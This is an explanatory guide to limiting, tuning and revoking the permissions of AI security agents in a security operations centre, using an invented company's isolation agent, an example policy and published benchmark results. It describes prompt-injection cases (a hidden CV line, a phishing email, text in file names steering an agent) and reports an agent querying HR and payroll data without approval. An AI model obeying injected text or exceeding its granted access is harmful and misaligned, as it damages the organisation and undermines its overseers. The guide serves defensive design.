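# Revoking and tuning AI agent permissions in a security operations centre

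## Security agents, their permissions and why these must be changeable

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's systems, investigates alerts and responds to attacks. Some SOCs now give part of this work to security agents. A security agent is software that uses a language model to choose steps and carry them out by calling tools. Tools are functions that, for example, search logs or disconnect a computer from the network. Each tool acts on a real system, so somebody has to decide what the agent may do with it. A permission is a rule that lets one identity perform one kind of action on a stated set of targets. Tuning an agent means changing its permissions, and how closely people supervise their use, while the agent is in service. Revoking a permission means withdrawing it before it expires.

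### From an alert to an isolated machine

An invented company has 4,000 workstations and 300 servers. Someone in its finance department opens an email attachment, which starts a script that tries to read the passwords stored on the workstation. The endpoint protection product reacts first. It consists of a small program on every workstation and server (the "endpoints") and a central service that receives their reports, and it raises an alert when activity on a machine matches an attack pattern.

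An analyst in the SOC picks up the alert and must find out whether the attack is real. The endpoint product mostly covers what happened on the machines, so the analyst turns to the log search system, or SIEM (security information and event management). *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber security agency, defines a SIEM as a platform that collects, centralises and analyses logs from across a network. The analyst can use it to check whether other people received the same attachment and whether the finance worker's account has signed in from an unfamiliar place. The findings go into a ticket system, where the team keeps the history of each case.

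If the attack is real, the analyst goes back to the endpoint product and isolates the workstation. Isolation blocks the machine's network traffic except for a few processes and destinations, so the intruder loses the connection and the team can go on investigating. This step, called containment, comes before cleaning the machine and resetting the passwords.

Many alerts are false, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that large numbers of them cause alert fatigue, in which analysts miss real incidents or reach them late. SOCs began to automate long before language models. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs playbooks, which are predefined steps for a given kind of event. A playbook for the finance alert might look the file up in a database of known malware, isolate the workstation if there is a match, and open a ticket. An engineer can read the whole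 playbook and list every kind of request it will send.

### What an agent changes

An agent receives the alert, a goal and a set of tools, but no such script. The model picks a tool, gets the result and uses it to pick the next tool. On the finance alert, it might search for the attachment, find a second recipient, look at that person's sign-ins and only then isolate a machine. A playbook could do the same only if someone had written that branch beforehand.

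Microsoft already ships a Security Alert Triage Agent, which starts when a supported alert appears, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. It closes the alerts it classifies as false and leaves the others open for an analyst. The permissions Microsoft lists for it allow it to read security data and manage alerts, but not to contain threats.

The invented company goes further by letting its isolation agent read endpoint alerts and isolate machines itself. The agent isolates about 60 machines a quarter and makes 30 tool calls a minute while it works. Both numbers are also invented.

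Access control for ordinary software starts from least privilege, which means giving an identity only the access its task needs. This is hard to apply when nobody can write down the steps of the task. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, asks its reviewers how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The draft also lists security agents among its possible use cases and assigns them an elevated risk because security data is sensitive.

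The company knows which tools it has connected and what kind of request each one sends, but it cannot know the order, number or targets of those requests. Since nobody can approve the sequence in advance, an agent's permissions have to restrict kinds of action, targets and quantities.

The number of actions an agent may take matters because agents are fast. Microsoft's *Isolate machine*, the reference page for the isolation command in Defender for Endpoint, gives a limit of 100 calls a minute and 1,500 an hour. If the isolation agent malfunctioned and used all of its 30 calls a minute to isolate machines, it would isolate 60 machines, the normal number for a quarter, in two minutes and all 4,000 workstations in about two and a half hours. The vendor's hourly cap would add only about twenty minutes to that time, so a company that wants a tighter limit has to set its own.

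The text an agent reads is also a risk, because much of what a SOC investigates, such as emails, scripts, file names and commands, is the work of attackers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains the danger. An application joins its developers' instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, and current language models enforce no boundary between the two. Prompt injection exploits this by making text that should be data take effect as an instruction. In the indirect form, the attacker never touches the AI system but leaves the text where the system will process it. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

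The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) describes a phishing email whose instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Similarly, an intruder at the invented company might put a sentence in a file name that leads the isolation agent to close the alert, or to isolate the servers that handle everyone's logins.

SQL injection, an older attack, also smuggles commands into a database through data fields, but parameterised queries fix it by stopping the database from running data as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will get an equivalent fix, because a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions to enforce. Training the model and marking untrusted text can make a successful attack less likely. To limit the remaining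 risk, he advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker can use the agent's tools directly, and to put the limits in deterministic software outside the model.

David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Taken literally, this rule would leave the isolation agent unable to do its job, because almost anything it investigates may contain an intruder's words, and an intruder has no right to isolate a machine. A SOC that lets such an agent act is accepting a risk, and the size of that risk depends largely on the agent's permissions. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

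### One request, from agent to endpoint product

Limits outside the model work on requests, so it helps to follow one. Suppose the invented company uses Microsoft's endpoint product. Before anything can happen, an administrator registers the agent as an application, as Microsoft describes for software that runs without a user. The registration gives the agent an identity, meaning an account that belongs to it alone, so that the company can tell its actions from a person's. The administrator then adds the permission `Machine.Isolate` and creates a secret, which works like a password. After that:

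1. The agent's software sends its application ID, the company's ID and the secret to Microsoft's sign-in service.
2. The service returns an access token, a time-limited credential that the software will present with each request. The token carries a list of the agent's permissions.
3. The model chooses to isolate the finance workstation. The software around the model turns that choice into a web request with the workstation's identifier, the token, the type of isolation and a compulsory comment, for example the alert number.
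4. The endpoint product checks the token. If the token is valid and `Machine.Isolate` is on the list, the product starts the isolation and sends back a confirmation. Otherwise it refuses.

In step 4 the endpoint product is the enforcement point, the component outside the model that allows or refuses each request. An injected instruction can change the request the model sends in step 3, but it cannot add a permission to the token.

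Administrators usually bundle permissions into a role and assign the role to an identity. For instance, the role for Microsoft's triage agent needs three permissions to handle cloud alerts: two to read data and one to manage alerts. Email alerts require two more, for reading message details and content. A company that wants only cloud triage can leave the agent without access to email.

The scope of a permission is the set of limits on it, which can cover actions, targets, data, quantity, time and conditions. `Machine.Isolate` by itself limits only the action. When a token comes from a person's credentials, Microsoft also limits the targets by requiring that the person have access to the device through its device group. Microsoft's page states this condition for people, and a company should not assume that it also applies to an application. If the isolation agent should isolate workstations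 but never servers, the company has to test whether the product refuses to isolate a server. If it does not refuse, the company needs a second enforcement point between the agent and the product.

### Authority and autonomy

An agent's authority is what it may do, and its autonomy is how independently it may do it. The two are easy to confuse because an agent that "can isolate machines" might do so unprompted, or might prepare the request and wait for an analyst to approve it.

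In the request above, the token determines the agent's authority. Nothing in the request shows whether an analyst saw it first, and the endpoint product would treat both agents the same way. Autonomy therefore needs a separate control, such as software that holds each isolation request until a person approves it. Booth and colleagues want access management to cover the full range from human approval to autonomous action, and autonomy levels name the points along that range.

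A company can change the two settings separately. It could remove the isolation agent's authority over servers while still letting the agent isolate workstations without approval, or it could leave the agent's authority over both in place and require approval every time. A company that has built only an on/off switch can only leave the agent as it is or turn it off.

### The two costs

Too much access does harm when an agent is wrong or when someone else gains control of it. The Australian Signals Directorate described the first case for playbooks, before agents were involved. A badly configured platform can mistake normal behaviour for an incident, isolate the machines involved and disrupt a service. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security work at the AI company Cerebras, told SC Media (2026) that in his experience an agent can identify an anomaly correctly and still lack the business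 context to foresee what its remedy will break. He added that changes to production systems often need preparation with the engineers who run them. On the second case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) lists excessive system access among the ways badly designed AI opens new paths for attackers.

The usual measure here is the blast radius, which is how much damage one wrong action or stolen credential could do. If the isolation agent wrongly isolates a workstation, one employee loses some working time, but wrongly isolating a server might stop payroll.

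Too little access slows the defence, because an intruder can keep working while the agent's request waits for a person to approve it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives speed as a reason to automate, since attackers automate too. Limiting what an agent can read can also make its actions more harmful. If the isolation agent cannot read sign-in logs, it has less evidence for telling an intruder from an administrator running an unusual script, and it will probably isolate more of the wrong machines. Bansal describes the general problem as finding how much context and authority a specific task needs, given that agents become more useful as they get more of both.

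This is guidance and professional opinion, and none of it measures how to weigh minutes of delay against wrong isolations. The answer surely differs between a hospital and a software firm, and it changes over time within one company. When the company first deploys the isolation agent, it has no record of how the agent behaves on its own network, so the first set of permissions is a guess. If the vendor later replaces the model, that record becomes a weaker guide. During a ransomware outbreak, each minute of delay does more harm. If somebody steals the agent's secret, they can misuse every permission it holds. A July 2026 notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) includes ways to interrupt or halt an agent among the controls that organisations may need. Halting the agent is the crudest adjustment and brings back the slow defence it was deployed to fix, whereas changing permissions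 one at a time allows smaller corrections.

### How many organisations have a policy

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), from the security training and research organisation SANS Institute, reports answers from 536 security and IT professionals. Of their organisations, 41% use generative AI for security tasks under strict policy, 39% use it informally with no policy, and 13% do not use it yet but want to.

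Every respondent's organisation was using AI or planning to, so the survey sample excludes organisations with no such plans. The question covered generative AI in general, from an analyst pasting a log into a chatbot to an agent that isolates machines. Even a strict chatbot policy may not mention agents' permissions, so the share of organisations with written rules for those permissions is probably below 41%. Vendors also helped pay for the survey, and the SANS Institute (2026) names 14 sponsors, including Microsoft and Google.

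Other surveys suggest the same, though they asked different questions. *The AI Security Gap*, by ISACA, a professional association for IT audit and governance, reports that 38% of organisations have a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% in 2025. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a vendor's summary of a separate SANS study, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools and 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

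Staff may also be unaware of a written policy that applies to them. Bromiley asked practitioners and a separate group of 57 senior security leaders the same question, and half of the leaders reported a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of the practitioners. Practitioners' most common complaint about governance, at 63%, was that they could not see where their organisation uses AI models and what those models expose.

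## Dividing an agent's access into separate permissions

A team that cannot see what data its AI exposes may learn about it from an auditor. Patel (2025), in *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, describes a large financial services firm whose SOC had introduced an agent to search logs, summarise alerts and draft tickets. An audit found that the agent had queried HR and payroll data without approval during a phishing investigation, to "gather full employee context". Patel does not name the firm or give a source, so the account illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

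Patel attributes the query to a vague prompt combined with overly broad access. A better prompt might have made the query less likely. A permission that covered email and sign-in logs but not HR systems would have blocked it, whatever the agent was trying to do.

### From workflows to limits

The design starts with a list of workflows, each a piece of work with a recognisable trigger, such as an alert or a request. Microsoft's guidance on agent identities recommends building roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as drafting a ticket, and separating the role that gathers evidence from the role that fixes things. The isolation agent has one workflow, triggered by an endpoint alert. The agent investigates the alert and isolates the workstation if the attack looks real.

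The company then lists every operation the workflow needs. The agent has to read the alert and the machine's recent activity, look up sign-ins, find other machines that hold the same file, comment on the ticket, isolate a workstation and release it. It does not have to close alerts, so the company leaves that operation out.

Each operation then gets limits on the action (the command itself), the target (the machine, account or ticket it touches) and the data (the records the agent may see). It also gets limits on quantity, time and condition, which set how often the agent may act, until when, and in what circumstances.

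*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar scheme that their team at Microsoft runs for agents in cloud network operations. It checks each request at five levels: the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values passed to the function, and the circumstances. For example, an agent may call the function that reads device information but not the one that changes settings, and a rule can restrict the agent to ten devices during an active incident. Most refusals came from the check on values. The team warns that without this check, an agent allowed to query devices could list the whole network.

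Ordinary roles often can't restrict the details of an action, such as the values it sets or the target it affects. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, gives an example from Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. A Kubernetes role can let an agent change how many copies of a program are running, but it can't stop the agent from setting that number to zero, which shuts the program down. Blocking zero requires a second rule that checks the content of the request. `Machine.Isolate` has the same gap, since it doesn't restrict which machines the agent can isolate.

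Here is a policy for the agent, with invented values:

```
Identity: isolation-agent-endpoint
Workflow: investigate an endpoint alert, contain the machine
Expires:  31 December 2026

1. READ the alert and the machine's activity
   from 7 days before the alert onwards
2. READ sign-in logs
   only for accounts that used the machine in that period
3. READ the names of other machines that hold the same file
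4. WRITE comments on the alert's ticket
5. ISOLATE the machine if it is a workstation, never a server
   only while a high-severity alert on it is under 30 minutes old
   at most 5 isolations in any 60 minutes
6. RELEASE a workstation that this identity isolated
   only within 24 hours of the isolation
7. REFUSE everything else
```

The agent isolates 60 machines a quarter, less than one a day, so the cap of five an hour should rarely restrict it. A malfunctioning agent would need 800 hours, or about 33 days, to isolate all 4,000 workstations. The wording "in any 60 minutes" matters because a counter that restarts on the hour would allow five isolations at 10:59 and five more at 11:00.

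The cap also slows the agent when it is right to isolate machines. If ransomware hit 40 workstations at once, the agent would not reach the last of them for seven hours, so people would have to isolate the rest or raise the cap.

### Five classes of action

Products offer hundreds of commands, and a company that judged each one from scratch would never finish. It can sort them by the kind of damage a mistake does:

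| Class | Example in a SOC | What a mistake leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Searching sign-in logs | No change, but possibly exposed data |
| Write | Editing a ticket | A changed setting or record that the agent can change back |
| Send | Emailing a supplier | A message that nobody can take back |
| Spend | Using a paid analysis service | Money or quota that has gone |
| Delete | Purging an email | A loss that only a saved copy or a rebuild can repair |

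Write and delete permissions are the hardest to tell apart. An action counts as a write only if the agent could reverse every change it made, in the same system and with the permissions it already has. Otherwise, it counts as a delete. Backups don't count as a way to reverse a change because they may fail. If they did count, an action labelled as a write would actually be a delete whenever the backup was misconfigured.

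Isolating a host is a write by this test, since the agent can reconnect the host through the same product. This depends on rule 6, which lets the agent release hosts. Without that permission, the agent could not undo its own isolations, and on a strict reading they would be deletes. Rule 6 is also risky, because an intruder could leave text on the isolated host that persuades the agent to reconnect it.

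Killing a process is a delete because the contents of its memory are lost even if the program starts again, and in an investigation they may have been the only evidence. Quarantining a file is also a delete. The product removes the file from its original location and keeps a copy for a set number of days, so the file can be restored only from that copy.

Other schemes classify actions differently. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), which describes an agent system for SOCs, classes disconnecting a host as irreversible and quarantining an inbox as reversible. The schemes differ on hosts partly because they differ on what has to be reversible. Reconnecting a host to the network doesn't recover the working time lost while it was disconnected. The write/delete test covers only the state of the system, so a company has to judge the blast radius separately.

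*SafeHarness* (2026) ranks tools in five tiers of rising risk: read-only, write, execute, network and destructive. "Execute" and "network" describe how a tool works, while classes such as "send" and "spend" describe its effect on the outside world. Effects seem a better basis for permissions, because one script can read files, email them and delete them in a single run. The company should put such a script in the read, send and delete classes.

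### The permissions of Microsoft's triage agent

Microsoft lists what its Security Alert Triage Agent needs for each type of alert:

| Alert type | May read | May manage | Data sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email and collaboration | Security Copilot, basic security data, email metadata, email content | Alerts | Defender for Office 365 |
| Cloud | Security Copilot, basic security data | Alerts | Defender for Cloud |
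| Identity | Security Copilot, basic security data | Alerts | Defender for Identity, Defender for Cloud Apps |

The cloud and identity rows have the same permissions and differ only in their data sources. An administrator who gave the cloud role every data source would widen the agent's access without changing its list of permissions.

Permission to manage alerts lets the agent assign an alert to itself, record a verdict and, if it judges the alert false, close it. One type of alert it handles reports that an intruder has taken over an account through a password spray, an attack that tries a few common passwords on many accounts. If the agent wrongly classified such an alert as a false positive, it would close the alert and the intruder would keep access to the account. The agent leaves a written explanation, but somebody has to open the closed alert to read it, and analysts who filter the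 queue for confirmed threats will not see the alert.

Closing an alert is a write, because the agent can reopen it, but any harm from closing it grows until someone does. Microsoft's list has no separate permission for recording a verdict without closing the alert, so a company that wants the agent only to record verdicts needs another control.

### Why the limits belong outside the prompt

A gateway could stop an agent from isolating more than five machines an hour, and this cap would still hold in the worst case that David C tells designers to assume. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) objects to relying on an instruction to the model instead, because the model can ignore it or an attacker can override it.

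An agent can also overstep its limits without any attacker involved. Malik and colleagues report that their agents regularly tried to use tools outside their scope because the models hallucinated abilities they did not have.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) compares defences against prompt injection on 76 test tasks. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and tells the model to ignore instructions inside it, left 40.2% of attacks successful. Repeating the user's request left 25.4% successful. A classifier that looks for injected text lowered the figure to 7.9%, but the agent then completed only 42.1% of its normal tasks, against 67.1% with no defence. Removing the tools a task did not need lowered attack success to 6.5% and left task completion at 69.7%. Even this rough limit, set by another language model before the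 agent started work, stopped more attacks than either change to the prompt.

A gateway can cap isolations only if every request passes through it. If the agent's own software held the credentials for the endpoint product, an attacker could steal them and bypass the cap. Podala Narasimha therefore keeps the credentials on the tool servers behind the gateway and gives the agent no direct route to the system it manages. He also puts rules inside that system where he can, because they still apply if someone gets around the gateway.

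A buyer can check this before signing a contract. Michael Scott, security chief at the vendor Immuta, suggests in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* that buyers ask for a demonstration in which an authorised agent requests data its task does not need. The product should refuse the request, not just report it afterwards. The firm in Patel's account could have run this test with one payroll query.

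### One identity for each workflow

Suppose the company gives the isolation agent a second workflow, sorting the emails that staff report as phishing. The agent must now read emails, many of them written by attackers. If both workflows share an identity, a sentence in a phishing email could lead the agent to isolate a workstation. If each workflow has its own identity, the email workflow has no permission to isolate anything. The software that starts the workflow must choose the identity, because a manipulated model could otherwise choose the more powerful one.

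Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent allowed to read confidential documents and send external email can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga therefore adds a list of forbidden combinations to each agent's scope and checks every request against what the agent has already done in the session. His system keeps this history for only one session, so it doesn't stop an attack that reads documents in one session and sends them in the next.

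*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would go further and attach permissions to the current task instead of a lasting agent identity. Microsoft prefers to keep the agent's identity stable and change its permissions. A company can combine the two approaches. The isolation agent keeps one identity for the workflow, which makes its logs easy to follow, while rules 1 to 5 tie most of its access to the alert it is handling.

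### When one agent calls another

The isolation agent cannot disable user accounts, but suppose the company also runs an account agent that can. If the isolation agent asks the account agent to disable the finance worker's account, and the account agent does so using its own permissions, then the isolation agent can in effect disable accounts. So can anyone who injects instructions into the isolation agent. Security engineers would call the account agent a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its own authority on behalf of a person or program that lacks it.

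Muruaga closes the gap by calculating a new scope each time one agent hands work to another. A scope S has four parts: the resources R, the action types A, the data classes D and the forbidden combinations X. The combined scope is:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When one agent gives another a task, the receiving agent keeps only the resources, actions and data that both agents' scopes allow, and it must obey the prohibitions of both. For example, if the isolation agent may read and isolate, and the account agent may read and disable accounts, then the account agent, when working for the isolation agent, may only read. A request to disable an account must come from someone who already has permission to disable it, such as an analyst.

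Limits on quantity need the same care. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues signed tokens that an agent can pass on. The new token covers the same action and resource, and its lifetime and number of calls cannot exceed the original's. In the paper's tests, the system rejected all nine attempts to extend such a token or use it in an unrelated session. Comparing each token only with its parent would still not enforce a cap like rule 5, because an agent with five isolations left could give five to each of three helpers. The company needs one counter for all of them.

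Sometimes a company wants a program to have more permissions than the agent that calls it. The agents that Malik and colleagues describe cannot change network devices, but they can pass a repair to a playbook that can. The team accepts this because engineers have reviewed the playbook's fixed steps. Those steps can still do harm if the agent supplies the wrong values, so a playbook that isolates machines would need its own check on targets and its own limit on how many it isolates.

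### Tests of systems that enforce tool policies

Researchers have tested several systems that check each tool call against a policy, mostly on the AgentDojo benchmark. In AgentDojo, an agent does office tasks in banking, travel, Slack and a workspace of email, calendar and files. Some of what it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Attack success is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

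*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses rules that name a tool and restrict the values it accepts, such as allowing Slack messages to only one person. The system blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model drafts the policy from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old policy with the new one. A change that adds permissions needs approval, while one that only removes them takes effect at once. Only 6% of changes needed approval. In the main test, the system approved these automatically to imitate a careless user, and attack success still fell to 1.0%. It fell to zero when a person reviewed the policies.

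Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote their policies by hand and froze them before testing. Their system also checks where sensitive values come from, so it refuses a payment if the payee's name appears only in untrusted text. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call himself after the first legitimate one, so that he could test the policy alone, whether or not the model would have fallen for an attack. He measured normal work separately.

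*NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into rules for tool calls, and *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test of a list of approved payees on 20 banking cases.

| System and model | Attack success, without → with | Task completion, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Roughly unchanged |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% under attack |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% under attack |
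| Bounded Agents, Claude models | 75–100% → 0% for data theft | 8.6 to 13.9 points lower |
| NOMOS, Gemma, banking tasks | 46.5% → 0% | Not compared here |
| aiAuthZ, two 2026 models | 0% → 0% | 100% → 80% without attacks |

The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Two direct comparisons with Progent suggest that its performance depends heavily on who writes the policy. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao had a model write Progent's policies, and the agent completed 59.6% of tasks under attack, against 74.9% with AgentCap. The model had often allowed only the values it expected, so legitimate calls with other values failed. Muruaga ran Progent with handwritten policies and found it about level with his own system on both security and completed tasks. The two comparisons used different models, but the handwritten policies seem to explain much of why Progent compared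 better in Muruaga's test.

The low attack figures also leave out attacks that need only one permitted action, which matter most for the isolation agent. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, Muruaga's system stopped all the data theft, but 60.4% of direct-harm attacks still succeeded because each needed only one action that the agent was allowed to take. Isolating the wrong workstation also takes only one permitted action, so the forbidden combinations don't prevent it, and only the limits on target, quantity and condition can contain the damage.

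Benchmark scores can also miss harm. *NOMOS* reports nine workspace cases in which agents running on Llama carried out deletions an attacker had ordered, but the benchmark did not score the attacks as successful. In a travel case, an injected calendar event got through because the rule the software enforced was weaker than the written clause it was based on. A company that turns its policy into settings can make the same mistake, so it should test the settings as well as read the policy.

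The models in the *aiAuthZ* test already resisted the attack without help, so the list of approved payees did not measurably reduce attack success. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Better models may reduce the benefit of strict rules, although a policy also limits honest mistakes and the use of stolen credentials, which the test did not measure. Results from office tasks also give little indication of how often a SOC agent would isolate the wrong machine.

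### What fine division costs

The isolation policy needs seven rules for one workflow, and somebody has to keep them correct as machines, products and duties change. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) treats who writes such policies as an unsolved problem, since the person who gives an agent a task may know little about security. SOC staff understand security, but they may not know which application depends on which server.

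An incomplete policy can fail badly. When Muruaga removed one forbidden combination from a policy, successful data theft on InjecAgent rose from zero to 39.9%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent, whose guarantees are only as good as its rules. Rules can also block each other. Using a program that checks a policy before it is deployed, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that no agent could use one of the permissions in their customer-service policy. One rule required another permission first, and a second rule forbade holding the two together.

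The burden does not have to grow with every tool. Muruaga needed between three and nine forbidden pairs for each area of work, including one with 32 tools, plus up to eight longer sequences. Malik and colleagues had the teams that own the tools write the rules instead of a central group, and the median time for a policy change fell from 5.3 days to 0.8. They also report that their system wrongly refused 0.3% of legitimate operations, which is one or two a day at the 450 daily agent operations they mention. These are the builders' own figures, and their numbers for total volume are not quite consistent, so the rate is only a rough guide.

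Some limits cannot be set because the product offers only a broad role. The company then has to build a gateway to enforce the limit, accept the wider permission or leave the operation to people. Many companies accept the wider permission for a trial and never revisit it. Patel describes trial accounts that still have broad access six months later, when daily work depends on them.

Just-in-time access is the usual remedy for permissions that remain after they are needed. An identity normally has only basic access, gains more for a particular job and loses it when the job is done. Microsoft recommends this for agents. It works well for an administrator who requests a role to make a change, but a SOC agent has to be ready to act at any hour.

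Microsoft's documentation for the triage agent shows how time-limited access can conflict with long-running background work. It warns that an agent running under a user account cannot use Privileged Identity Management, which activates roles for a limited time, or a Temporary Access Pass, a short-lived sign-in code, because neither supports such work. Microsoft instead advises giving the account a distant expiry date, since the agent stops when its sign-in lapses. The warning covers user accounts, not the dedicated agent identities that Microsoft recommends. Malik and colleagues' agents have a related problem because they borrow the authority of a person who must have an active session, and there may be no active session after hours.

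Software, rather than a person, can grant the short-lived access. In one of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's policies, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. Their system typically issues a token in less than a tenth of a millisecond. Rule 5 of the isolation policy similarly lets the agent isolate a workstation only while a fresh, serious alert exists for that workstation. An intruder who knows how to set off such an alert can deliberately trigger this permission, so the ban on isolating servers and the hourly cap have to apply even when the alert is real.

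## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

The seven rules for the isolation agent limit what it may do, but they don't determine whether a person sees an action before it happens. The company has to decide that by choosing an autonomy level, which can differ between operations.

A single approval level for the whole agent works badly. The agent makes 30 tool calls a minute, nearly all of them searches, so an analyst who had to approve every call would get a new request every two seconds. If the company dropped approval altogether, isolations would also go through unchecked.

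### Five levels and three tiers

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy for SOC work, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars. At level 0, analysts do everything by hand. At level 1, software ranks alerts or recommends steps, and an analyst decides. At level 2, the software prepares a response but waits for approval before critical steps. At level 3, it handles defined tasks alone, such as removing phishing emails, and analysts step in when it flags something unusual. At level 4, the software handles whole incidents through to recovery, and people audit its decisions from time to time.

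*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) uses nearly the same steps, labelled L0 to L4, but distinguishes more sharply between L2 and L3. At L2, a person approves each action. At L3, an accountable person sets limits in advance and the machine acts within them, while a supervisor can veto an action and checks a sample afterwards. Ghanem thinks most disputes about "human oversight" are really about whether people mean L2 or L3.

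*SENTINEL-RL* sorts actions into three tiers, numbered in the opposite order, so tier 3 has the strictest control. Searches are in tier 1 and run automatically. Reversible containment is in tier 2 and runs only after a second language model (the "critic") has checked the reasoning behind it. Irreversible actions are in tier 3 and need an analyst's approval before they run.

| What the software does | Mohsin and colleagues | Ghanem | *SENTINEL-RL* |
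|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only supplies information | Level 0 | L0 | – |
| Recommends, and a person acts | Level 1 | L1 | – |
| Acts once a person approves | Level 2 | L2 | Tier 3 |
| Acts alone within limits | Level 3 | L3 | Tier 2 |
| Acts alone, with review afterwards at most | Level 4 | L4 | Tier 1 |

The rows match only roughly. In one of Mohsin and colleagues' examples of level 2, a platform starts isolating machines as soon as it detects malware, but waits for an analyst before isolating a critical server. On Ghanem's scale, the same workflow is L3 for ordinary machines and L2 for the critical server. A level describes an action on a kind of target, so a single label for the whole platform hides this difference.

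Of the three, only Mohsin and colleagues report trying out their levels. They put an assistant called CyberAlly, built on an OpenAI language model, into a simulated SOC that defended a seaport against a team of attackers. It started at level 1, did most of its work at level 2 and reached level 3 for some low-risk tasks. They report that the average response time fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes and the share of false positives from 70% to 35%. Analysts sometimes had to reverse blocks that the assistant had made by mistake. The paper describes no control group and doesn't compare the levels, so these figures are no reason to prefer level 3 to level 2. Some of the improvement may also have come from the defenders getting more practice.

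*SENTINEL-RL* reports tests of detection and speed, but not of its tiers. Its headline figure, a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle, leaves out the time the analyst takes to decide. The timing stops when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen, although the paper describes the cycle as including human approval. The paper is also inconsistent about where approval applies. It requires a person's click before any change to infrastructure in one passage, but lets tier 2 go ahead without one in another. Ghanem's article is conceptual and reports no experiment.

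### What an agent can do and what it may do

It is tempting to give an agent more freedom because it performs well. Mohsin and colleagues build this into a formula for autonomy, A, which runs from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk, and T is the analysts' trust in the system, which grows with its track record and its ability to explain its decisions. The two λs are weights. Suppose the company gives server isolation a complexity of 0.5 and the maximum risk of 1, sets both weights to 0.5, and trusts the agent at 0.8. Then A = 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.85, which is above the paper's range of 0.7 to 0.8 for level 3. At full trust, A equals 1 however risky the task is. The formula also has no term for whether anyone can undo the action. Its factors are reasonable ones to consider, but I wouldn't use it to set a permission.

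*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework, written at ExxonMobil, that separately rates a system's capability from C1 to C5 and its allowed autonomy from A1 to A5. The capability level sets the maximum autonomy level, so a C4 system can get A4 at most. Reviewers start at that maximum and move down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where a person starts every task, the system needs a redesign.

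The paper describes two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each of its component agents rates only C3, but together they can plan and carry out a repair from a general request, so the team rated the whole system C4. It runs at A3, under supervision, because a careless repair could corrupt data downstream. The other system answers engineers' questions about oil-field equipment. It rates C3 but runs at A2, which allows only advice, because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues give no error or incident figures for either system, so we don't know how much harm the lower levels prevented.

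The separation is still useful when a vendor replaces the model behind an agent. A better model may raise the ceiling, but somebody must decide separately whether the agent may do more. The A levels are too coarse for a SOC, though, because A3 covers both actions that wait for approval and reversible actions that don't. A company that records "A3" for the isolation agent still hasn't specified whether an analyst must approve an isolation before it happens.

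### Blast radius and reversibility

Whether an action needs a person's approval or can run automatically depends mostly on its blast radius and reversibility. An action is reversible here if someone can undo it before the damage spreads. A command that is easy to undo in the product may not count as reversible if harm outside the product spreads before anyone notices.

Isolating a workstation passes both tests fairly easily. If the isolation was a mistake, one employee can't work, will probably call the help desk, and gets the machine back in minutes.

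Isolating a server uses the same command, and the release is just as quick. But if the server runs payroll, hundreds of people may go unpaid while someone works out what happened, and reconnecting it won't undo the harm from a missed payment deadline. The worst case is isolating a server that the release depends on, such as the one that handles everyone's logins, because analysts may then be unable to sign in to release it.

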